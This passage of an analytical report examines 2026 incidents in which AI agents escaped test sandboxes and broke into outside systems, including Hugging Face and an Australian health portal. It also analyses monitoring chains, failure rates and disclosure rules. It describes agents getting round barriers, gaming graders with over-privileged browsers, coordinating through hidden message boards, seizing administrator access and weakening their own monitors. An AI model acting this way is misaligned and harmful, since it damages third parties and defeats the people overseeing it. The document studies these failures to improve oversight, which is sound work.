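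The engineering reading also explains much of OpenAI's case. A shared mirror let supposedly isolated agents act as a group, and signing keys that some agents had left in open storage let other agents become administrators days later. The way a developer sets up a model can also change its behaviour a great deal. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its agents the instructions and harness of its commercial coding product, and their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100.

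A 100-fold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers in July, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and nobody outside the company has reported repeating them.

Companies have an incentive to interpret these incidents as engineering failures, since customers will worry less about a misconfigured test than about a model that behaves badly. In its statement, Meta attributed the error to its contractor. According to ETV Bharat, Google said the incident was not a sign that its AI had acted against its training. OpenAI had the same incentive but described its own incident as misaligned behaviour.

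### The case for alignment

The agents at OpenAI understood their clear instructions and put enormous effort into getting around them. No fault in the mirror made them do that, since people who find a security flaw at work don't usually go on to break into another organization's systems.

Every complex service has unknown flaws, and better models will find more of them. The mirror that OpenAI rebuilt in July stayed secure for less than two days. If containment is the only thing keeping a model off the internet, the developer has to stop every escape attempt. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

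OpenAI softens its admission by calling the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination doesn't look so rare, given that more than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other notes since May.

### How both can be true

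The two causes were also connected, because faulty training environments had helped teach the model its bad habits. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and used them to change the time. The grader rewarded it. In another task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a weakness that let it copy the original, and was rewarded for that too.

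A model trained on broken tasks, with carelessly granted permissions and a grader that checks only the result, will learn to treat barriers as part of the problem to solve. OpenAI's review found that probing of barriers became more common over part of a training run that helped produce the model. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the improvised message board and the route to the internet existed. These infrastructure faults made the model's behavior worse, and the model then found more faults.

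It is hard to divide the blame between the sandbox and the training tasks. Fixing only the sandbox leaves a model that has learned to look for holes, while retraining without repairing the tasks may produce another model that does the same. OpenAI says it tries to correct broken tasks, but that the scale of training makes it difficult to ensure every task can be solved as intended, so training will probably still encourage some of this behavior.

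In the Irregular cases, by contrast, nothing Anthropic has published suggests that broken training tasks taught Claude to attack real companies. A false statement in the prompt and an open connection were enough to lead to the attacks. A better-behaved model would have done less harm but might still have made the first break-in.

### The safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced their safeguards for these tests. OpenAI ran its agents without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, or the standing instructions and second reviewing model that it uses in its products. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. This was sensible, because if a model refuses to attack anything or a filter interrupts it, the test doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around the filter.

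Both companies say that their normal safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour. METR didn't test this, but it also thinks OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. This is somewhat reassuring for customers, but it doesn't make the tests safer. Developers will keep running tests without those safeguards to measure the most dangerous skills, at the point when they know least about a new model.

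Anthropic concludes that testing a model with safeguards removed is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A developer that deliberately removes one safeguard therefore has to strengthen another. It can also keep some safeguards in place. A classifier that blocks an agent's commands changes the test result, but a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts a person doesn't affect the result unless that person stops the run.

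## Checking that monitoring runs and that people act on it

Leaving a monitor on during a dangerous test helps only if someone stops the test when it goes wrong. That takes six steps:

1. The infrastructure records what the agent does.
2. The monitor reads the record.
3. The monitor flags the harmful part.
4. The alert reaches a person.
5. That person understands what it means.
6. Someone with the authority to stop the run does so, and the run actually stops.

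A chain like this one fails if any single link fails, whereas defence in depth lets harm through only if several safeguards all fail. If each of the six links independently held 90% of the time (an invented figure), the whole chain would hold 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time.

A developer that publishes how often its monitor catches sample attacks has measured only the third link in the chain. Suppose five links, including the monitor, each work 99% of the time, but staff are reluctant to interrupt expensive runs and act on only half the alerts they understand. The whole chain then works 47.5% of the time. A perfect monitor would raise that to 48%, while persuading staff to act on three quarters of the alerts would raise it to 71%.

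### What people at OpenAI knew before July 20

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. The earliest chance that anyone is known to have noticed came around May 26, when agents first used the package mirror to reach the internet. An internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did about this, but the agents kept their access.

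On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The responders apparently missed that agents had made themselves administrators of the mirror the previous evening.

The agents kept that access for about eight days, until their heavy use knocked the mirror offline late on July 4. This time responders found the break-in and repaired the mirror. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, which the June responders had identified a week earlier, or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem as a flaw in the mirror. On July 6, someone or something tried three times to reach outside addresses through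 the rebuilt mirror and failed. The cyber tests resumed the next day.

OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert until July 19, 11 days after agents had regained internet access and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. By then, Hugging Face had discovered the attack on its own and had announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

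The alert on July 19 concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's mirror during its own investigation.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff had | Where the chain broke | Days until July 20 |
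|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team's own observation of forbidden internet access | Apparently between that team and anyone who would stop the runs | 55 |
| June 27 | An alert, correctly traced to the test | The decision to let the test continue | 23 |
| July 5 | Evidence that agents controlled the mirror | Understanding, since leaders didn't know about the message board | 15 |
| July 8 to 13 | No alert | The monitor's view, since nothing read the agents' reasoning in these tests | 12, from July 8 |
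| July 19 | An alert | It held, but slowly | 1 |

The 55 days run from OpenAI's first known observation to its recognition of how serious the problem was. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, and OpenAI took nine days to discover it. For most of the 55 days, somebody at OpenAI knew part of what was happening.

If the three warnings before the attack were independent and each had the 53% chance of success calculated above, all three would fail only about 10% of the time. The 53% figure is invented, so this proves little, but a shared cause seems more likely than bad luck. The cause may be that people handled each warning as a separate technical problem, and nobody was responsible for considering them together.

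### Was it reasonable to let the test run?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The on-call staff's decision is partly defensible. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so an alert that its agents appear to be hacking isn't surprising. Stopping a large run also wastes computing time and annoys colleagues. How harshly to judge the decision depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

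But the responders had more than an ambiguous alert. They had found agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanging messages and moving through the network, and neither was part of the task. Knowing that the activity came from a test should have worried them more, because it meant that the sandbox wasn't isolating the agents.

OpenAI's new default for its most severe alerts is to pause the run unless responders can quickly show that the alarm is false. The June responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have stopped the run if the alert had received the highest rating, though it is far from certain that it would have. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours require escalation and who may pause a run.

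### Five and a half hours on July 19

All six links eventually held on July 19, but responders began stopping the test runs only at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the 12:03 alert. In the meantime, at 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with those sensor credentials might be able to interfere with the next alert.

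OpenAI's new targets allow 30 minutes to notify people and another 30 to decide. If the same limits had applied to this alert, the pause would have come at about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. Half an hour is a short time to wake people and explain a complicated incident, but a slower response gives an agent more time to do damage.

Carrying out the shutdown also took longer than ordering it. By July 23 staff reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models behind the attack, but they then found another version, which handled little traffic, and shut it down on July 29. To be sure that it has stopped a model, a developer needs to be able to list every running copy.

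Monitoring and follow-up have worked better elsewhere at OpenAI. The company took another internal model offline after serious misbehaviour and worked on new safeguards before bringing it back. The blogger Zvi praised OpenAI for this and for a candid report.

### How much of this outsiders have checked

The account of May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the period from July 7 to July 13, so their review did not cover the first three rows of the table. OpenAI had little to gain from inventing missed warnings, but it might have left some out.

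At least one other group of people at OpenAI may have known that its agents were leaving each other messages on systems they shouldn't have been using. A September article in Fortune (2026) describes research by a group called Nightingale into OpenAI agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. The researchers infer from this circumstantial evidence that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down.

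The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents like these systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To find out whether warnings were missed, the investigators would also need to choose which dates to examine.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, nine days before the June alert, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine, not to take part in a hacking test. When the site blocked its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks and read files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

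The action was in OpenAI's records, but nobody recognized it at the time. The company found it when it reviewed past runs after the July incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents released in the Australian parliament. The dates below are in Australian time, which puts the break-in on June 19.

| Step | Completed | Time since the previous step |
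|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team documents the break-in | By August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | September 10 | 29 days |
| Agency staff read the email | September 11 | About 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | September 15 | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | September 19 | 4 days |

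(The widely quoted figure of 84 days, which Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives for the delay before the email, counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.)

The first delay was a failure of monitoring, but OpenAI's security team already knew when the second began, and that one lasted 29 days. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

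The flaw stayed open while OpenAI investigated, because only the agency could close it. The agency's staff did so within four days of reading the email, including a weekend. Waiting for the facts is a natural instinct, and a premature warning can waste people's time, but in this case waiting delayed the fix.

Services Australia was also poorly prepared to detect the break-in or receive a warning about it. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency's own systems had not detected the break-in either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why. Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but Services Australia noticed nothing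 in nearly three months, so a developer can't assume that victims will complain when its own monitoring fails.

Looking for missed incidents afterwards is expensive. OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations of incidents. The week before the hearing, it said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI uses its own AI models for much of the reading, so the results depend on those models being competent and honest. The review does show that OpenAI had kept the necessary records, since it could not have found the Medicare case without them.

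Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the Australian government plans to require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and security incidents immediately, under legislation due in 2027. A reporting rule would have removed most of the 29 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before them, because the company had not yet noticed the incident.

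### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products, which it had switched off or left out for these tests, would have identified the July attack as unsafe. The claim rests on three kinds of evidence, some better than others.

The first is that the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests would have flagged the agents' work. This is very likely true, but we can learn little about the escape from it. ExploitGym consists entirely of dangerous cyber requests, so the classifiers would have flagged even an agent that was doing exactly what the testers wanted, and they would have prevented the attack by stopping the test itself.

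The second is the sharp drop in attacks on outside infrastructure when agents received the product's instructions and harness. This is evidence about how often agents misbehave, but it doesn't show that anyone would have caught the ones that still did.

The third is the most relevant. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a feature called auto-review, in which a second model checks commands that need special permissions before they run, and blocks the risky ones or prompts the user. OpenAI gave this model a set of transcripts from the July incident, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

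These results are encouraging, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and they test the reviewer on an incident that OpenAI already understood. They also use a recorded agent, which can't react to being blocked. In July, agents that met a barrier usually looked for another way, so a real agent might have kept trying until the reviewer let an action through. Asking the user doesn't help much either in a test with tens of thousands of agents and nobody watching each one.

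OpenAI similarly says that its new monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running in July. That may well be right, but the alert on June 27 came 14 days before the breach, and people let the test continue.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened monitoring during ordinary coding tasks and that, in several other cases, agents had launched software with monitoring switched off, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports. OpenAI already required auto-review for all internal use of Codex and expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), no automatic system stopped either of the two agents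 that weakened monitoring, and neither case received the severity rating that pages the security team immediately.

The two cases show that auto-review can fail even when it is in place. They are too few to establish how often it fails, and they involved different behaviour from the July attack. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring.

Staff or systems at OpenAI detected both October cases on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). That is much faster than in the spring and summer, when detection took weeks, at least for incidents that OpenAI has found. The company still doesn't know why the agents did it. The Standard reports that OpenAI is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

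OpenAI's claim is plausible for customers who use Codex with all its safeguards, which would probably have made an attack like July's much harder. The claim is weak evidence about the company's own research, where people switch safeguards off for good reasons and the most capable models run first.

### How much the monitor sees

Later in October METR published the results of a separate test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. It estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. It also found weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

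Monitoring that covers 75% of an agent's actions could include part of almost every incident, or it could miss one incident in four completely. If the missed actions were random, 75% would be quite good, because ten harmful actions, each with an independent 25% chance of going unread, would all go unread only about once in a million times. But real gaps are rarely random. If an agent launches a program outside the monitor's reach, the monitor misses all ten actions. An assessor therefore needs to know what kinds of activity the monitor misses.

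### What investigators could still stop

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small unauthorized deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The last step in oversight would therefore have worked once people decided to look hard and act.

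Both halves of METR's finding hold only if people actually decide this. In June, people at OpenAI investigated, understood much of what they found, and gave it a low priority. METR's finding is therefore compatible with the missed warnings, and together they suggest that in early 2026 the limiting factor was how quickly people took a warning seriously.

METR acknowledges limits to its assessment. Companies could withdraw without anyone being told, and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. Still, METR had access to the companies' strongest internal models, and the companies had no right to veto the report.

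The finding covers only February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR expected unauthorized deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026 but doesn't seem to have published one yet. Until it does, a developer that cites the early-2026 result is relying on a judgment about weaker models, made before the events of the summer.

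## Estimating how often infrastructure fails

A reader judging a developer's claims would want to know how often failures like these happen, but nobody outside the companies can currently work that out. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities for failure. Companies publish some of their failures but rarely the number of opportunities.

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins in July 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Many more have followed, but we can't estimate how often infrastructure fails without also knowing the total number of runs, since ten failures would be alarming in a hundred runs but remarkably few in a billion.

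### What the public list contains

The table lists the main failures from 2025 and 2026 that developers or outsiders have made public.

| Developer or tester | Fault | Share or number affected | How long it lasted | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Unauthorized change to Grok's prompt | Not published | A few hours, May 2025 | Not stated |
| xAI | Update restored old instructions | Not published | 16 hours, July 2025 | xAI staff |
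| Anthropic | Bugs and a misconfiguration in serving | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour | August 5 to September 18, 2025 | Users complained |
| Anthropic | Bioweapon filters off for contractors | 133 million chats | May 2025 to April 2026 | Apparently Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Reward code had access to the reasoning | About 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes | Not published, but several models | Anthropic |
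| OpenAI | Graders received the reasoning | 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes | Not published | OpenAI, with a new scan |
| Anthropic | A bug and two harmful changes in Claude Code | Not published | March and April 2026 | Users complained |
| Anthropic | Contractor's test environments online by mistake | 7 runs with break-ins | At least January to July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Google | Same contractor | 3 companies broken into | May 2026 | Not stated |
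| Meta | Same contractor | At least 1 outside service | Not published | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Shared login and vulnerabilities in the package mirror | About 700 agents in the attack | About May 26 to July 20, 2026 | OpenAI saw signs, Hugging Face found the attack |
| OpenAI | Nobody recognized a break-in at an Australian health website | 1 website | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, in a later review |
| OpenAI | Agents could post on a German wiki | About 17,000 posts | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers made it public |
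| OpenAI | Agents weakened or avoided monitoring | Two agents, and several other cases | Detected the same day in two cases | OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Online test without live monitoring | 10 of 122 runs | July 25 to 28, 2026 | Its security team |

Only four of the fifteen rows give a share. One is a share of requests in a single bad hour, two are shares of training episodes, and one is a share of test runs, so averaging them would be meaningless.

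Anthropic and OpenAI account for ten of the rows. Both have published long accounts of their failures, so their share of the table doesn't show that their infrastructure is worse than anyone else's. A developer that doesn't appear in the table may have excellent engineers, or it may not look for failures or publish the ones it finds.

The table's fifteen rows represent at most thirteen separate causes, because Anthropic, Google and Meta each have a row for what Irregular, their contractor, called the same security issues. The error that exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it would count as three failures if we counted by model.

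Visible failures tend to end sooner, as xAI's two did, while the bioweapon filters stayed off for about eleven months. Failures that were both short and silent would almost certainly be missing from the table, and there may be many of them.

Outsiders keep adding to the list of known incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the German wiki had received about 20 edits in the decade before OpenAI's agents arrived and left roughly 17,000 posts. The posts were easy to spot once somebody looked, but on a busy site they might have blended in.

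Some incidents can't go into any developer's count because nobody can confidently say whose AI was involved. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), the research lab Transluce found that AI agents had made crude attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. Transluce told the Canadian government on September 28, four months after the first attempt. Their tactics resembled those of agents that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but Transluce didn't confidently attribute these attempts to the company.

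### Ten runs out of 122

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is one of the few published sources that give both the number of incidents and the total number of runs. It describes an exercise comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. AISI ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet.

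That is 8.2% of runs. With so few runs, chance could have changed the result considerably. The 95% interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) is about 4.5% to 14%.

The average combines models with very different results. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the ten runs must have involved Mythos 5.

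| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and its rate of bad runs had stayed the same, there would have been about 26 bad runs instead of 10. The 8.2% figure therefore depends partly on which models AISI chose.

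These intervals are also too narrow, because they assume each run was independent of the others. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The same events could reasonably count as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident.

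More importantly, the 8.2% describes what agents did when AISI deliberately gave them internet access, not how often infrastructure fails. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it normally did in its cyber tests.

AISI did report some infrastructure faults in the same exercise. It had misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. The share of runs with this fault would be a true infrastructure failure rate, though only for one exercise. AISI also had no monitor for watching the runs live. It noticed the problem on July 28, the fourth day, because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent that used an ordinary connection might not have triggered that alert.

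### One in 23,500, or one in 69 million

Anthropic's searches of its own records come closer to measuring how often a fault occurs. In July, Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it searched, or about one in 23,500.

In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The first known break-in therefore happened about three months earlier than Anthropic had originally reported.

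Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than one in 23,500, but both figures are based on almost the same break-ins. The lower rate has a much larger denominator, and most of those 481 million transcripts presumably come from work in which a break-in was never likely. A company that wanted to look good could quote the lower rate without saying anything false.

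Neither figure tells us how often a test environment was online when it should have been offline. For that, we would need the number of runs with an open connection, including those in which Claude never used it. Anthropic's July report doesn't give this number. Perhaps we can estimate it, because the number of break-ins should equal the number of open runs multiplied by the chance that an agent misuses an open connection:

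break-ins = open runs × chance of misuse

But the chance of misuse varies widely between models and tests. In AISI's test, it was about 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated exercise built by Anthropic, which had a similar misconfiguration and no solution within the permitted scope. Six break-ins would imply about 8 open runs if the chance was 80%, and about 200 if it was 3%. The true number could easily lie outside this range, since none of these tests closely matches the original ones.

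The same equation shows that incidents can fall without any improvement in the infrastructure. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time in Anthropic's simulations. If Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with one of them and left every faulty setting in place, break-ins might have fallen by more than half. They would rise again with a model that misbehaved more often. To evaluate the infrastructure, an assessor should count open connections, whether or not an agent used them.

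### How much the searches could have missed

Anthropic's second search found all four incidents that the company already knew about, which is a useful test but a small one. A search that catches each incident with probability s will catch all four with probability s⁴, which is about 5% when s is 47%. The result is therefore good evidence that the search catches at least about half of such incidents, but it can't establish much more than that. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it broadened the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

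Claude's part in the review is another reason for caution. Anthropic separately tested some new monitors that read chains of thought after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The large search did find that incident, so it doesn't have exactly the same weakness, but transcripts that mislead one AI reader may well mislead others.

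The search also had a threshold, because Anthropic reported only that it had found nothing of similar or worse severity. In a milder case reported by ABC News, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Whether to count such a case depends on the purpose of the count. It did little harm, but it shows that an agent could send something to a real police website during what was meant to be an exercise.

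The cause attributed to a known incident can change after publication. Anthropic has since taken back much of its July judgment that the break-ins were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now thinks that the models acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. It also regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline, so they belong in a table of infrastructure failures. But a count of failures caused by infrastructure alone would have been different in August than after the reassessment.

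### Borrowing numbers from ordinary software

Developers publish very little about their own systems, so one might borrow a figure from software that outsiders can inspect. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanning tool from the Chinese company Tencent that has more than 1,400 rules for recognizing known vulnerabilities in over 75 pieces of AI software, an average of about 19 rules each. The paper lists vLLM, which runs models for users, and Ray, which spreads work across many machines, among the software that people now routinely deploy.

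The count of nineteen known vulnerabilities per program can't be read as a failure rate, because it depends on how hard people have looked. Each rule records a flaw that somebody found. A program with two rules may be well made, or nobody may have studied it closely. Many of the flaws also affect only old versions.

Even deciding whether a particular copy of the software is vulnerable can be difficult. Scanners often compare its version number with a list of affected versions. AI projects number their releases irregularly, so an ordinary scanner can miss a vulnerable copy or flag a safe one. Yang and colleagues wrote their own procedure for comparing versions, and their tool distinguishes verified findings from inferred ones.

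The frequency of such flaws is probably a poor guide to their frequency at frontier developers. Yang and colleagues describe software that individuals and small teams often run with little security expertise, and often connect directly to untrusted networks. Anthropic and OpenAI employ security engineers and have much more to lose. But a firewall around a company's internal services does little against an agent already working inside it. Engineers may have left an internal server without a login because only colleagues could reach it, and thousands of agents can now reach it too.

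The kinds of flaw transfer better. Yang and colleagues say that serious risks are often mundane, such as a server that anyone can use without logging in or a settings file that reveals passwords. OpenAI's unprotected signing keys were a flaw of this kind.

Bug counts such as the one in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* have a similar limit, because they don't measure how many training runs each bug affected. A bug in a popular function that could spoil thousands of runs counts the same as a bug in an obscure function that might never spoil any.

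People keep finding such flaws in widely used software, even though thousands can read the code. A frontier developer's private code has had far fewer readers, so a claim that it has no such flaws is hard to believe.

A developer could get a much better estimate by running this kind of tool on all of its own servers every week. The scans would show what share of the servers had a known flaw and how long each flaw went unfixed. This would give the developer an actual rate, although it would leave out unknown vulnerabilities.

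### What one in 100,000 means

Suppose a developer's infrastructure fails in one run out of 100,000. A developer that does 1,000 runs a day would have a failure about every 100 days, and one that does 100,000 runs a day would have about one a day. A collection of transcripts as large as the one Anthropic searched would contain about 4,800 failures.

Now suppose the larger company halves its failure rate while its agents do ten times as many runs. Its staff will have five failures a day to deal with instead of one, even though the company can truthfully say its infrastructure has become twice as reliable. A developer should therefore publish both the rate and the total.

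A developer would also need a lot of data to show that the rate is this low. By the same arithmetic as in the audit of training samples, it would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. This assumes that the developer would notice every failure. If it would notice only half of them, it would need about 600,000 runs.

Real failures also cluster, so a clean record is less reassuring than these figures suggest. A wrong setting in an environment affects every run there until someone corrects it. A developer that averages one failure a day might therefore have none for a year and then 365 in an afternoon, and anyone who checked its record just before then would have found nothing wrong.

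### How reporting rules change the count

Companies decide which failures to publish, within legal limits, and a change in those decisions can look like a change in the failures themselves. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models. The same day, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how it would handle such cases in future.

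The six reports described in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) cover more than six events. One concerns 27 summaries in which a model had inserted unauthorized instructions to itself, and another concerns files that models uploaded to the public internet on two occasions. OpenAI warned against using the reports to judge how often misalignment occurs. It also said that they were not a comprehensive account of the cases it knew about, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

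OpenAI's choice of what to publish makes counting failures harder still. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This is sensible if the aim is to help other researchers, who learn little from repeated examples, but a failure could become more common while OpenAI publishes fewer reports of it. OpenAI has already used similar reasoning about the wiki incident. CNA reports that the company explained not disclosing it by saying that it wasn't a security incident and that it resembled behaviour already reported.

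Many infrastructure failures would also fall outside the framework. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. If a monitor stops running for a month but the model behaves well throughout, there is no misalignment to report.

Under the framework, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline. The Hugging Face incident would have required one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The most serious cases may therefore still take the longest to appear.

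These deadlines are much shorter than OpenAI's earlier delays. In one of the six cases, from October 2025, a model that was supposed to cite a source uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite that file. OpenAI discovered this about seven months later, on May 25, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It told the public 114 days after that. The case with the altered summaries was more recent, but OpenAI still took 27 business days to publish it after discovering it on August 9.

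OpenAI has acknowledged that in the past it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). If it now publishes each case within days, the number of reports will rise in late 2026 even if the number of failures doesn't. For at least the first year, it is safest to attribute a rise to more frequent reporting rather than to more failures.

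OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and the company says the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI has signed one such standard, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report some other serious harms.

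California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

These laws will probably add little to a count of infrastructure failures, because lawmakers wrote them with disasters in mind. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under that definition, a developer would not have to report that 8% of training episodes had exposed the model's reasoning, or that filters had been off for 133 million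 chats.

The deadlines also start only once a company knows about an incident, which would have been a problem in the Medicare case too. A developer with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report, so it may look safer than a competitor that searches its records carefully.

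## How the risk changes when AI writes the infrastructure

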